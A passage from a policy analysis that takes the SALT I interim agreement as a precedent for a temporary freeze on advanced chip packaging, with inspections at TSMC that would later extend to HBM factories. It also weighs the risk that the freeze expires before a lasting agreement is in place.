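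SALT I is a precedent for a temporary rule. Its Interim Agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missiles for five years while the two countries negotiated a lasting treaty (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)*, 2022). Temporary rules can also prepare the way for stronger ones. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Inspectors who had spent a year counting packages at TSMC would have procedures and working relationships they could take to HBM factories.

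The main risk is that the temporary measure ends before its replacement is ready. The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign SALT II until June 1979, well after the five-year SALT I interim agreement had expired. A packaging freeze would leave less time to negotiate a replacement, because Intel is already starting to produce its alternative to CoWoS. Governments that began with a packaging freeze would need to negotiate access to HBM factories and logic fabs from the first day, and set the freeze to expire before Intel and the OSATs could replace most of the lost output.
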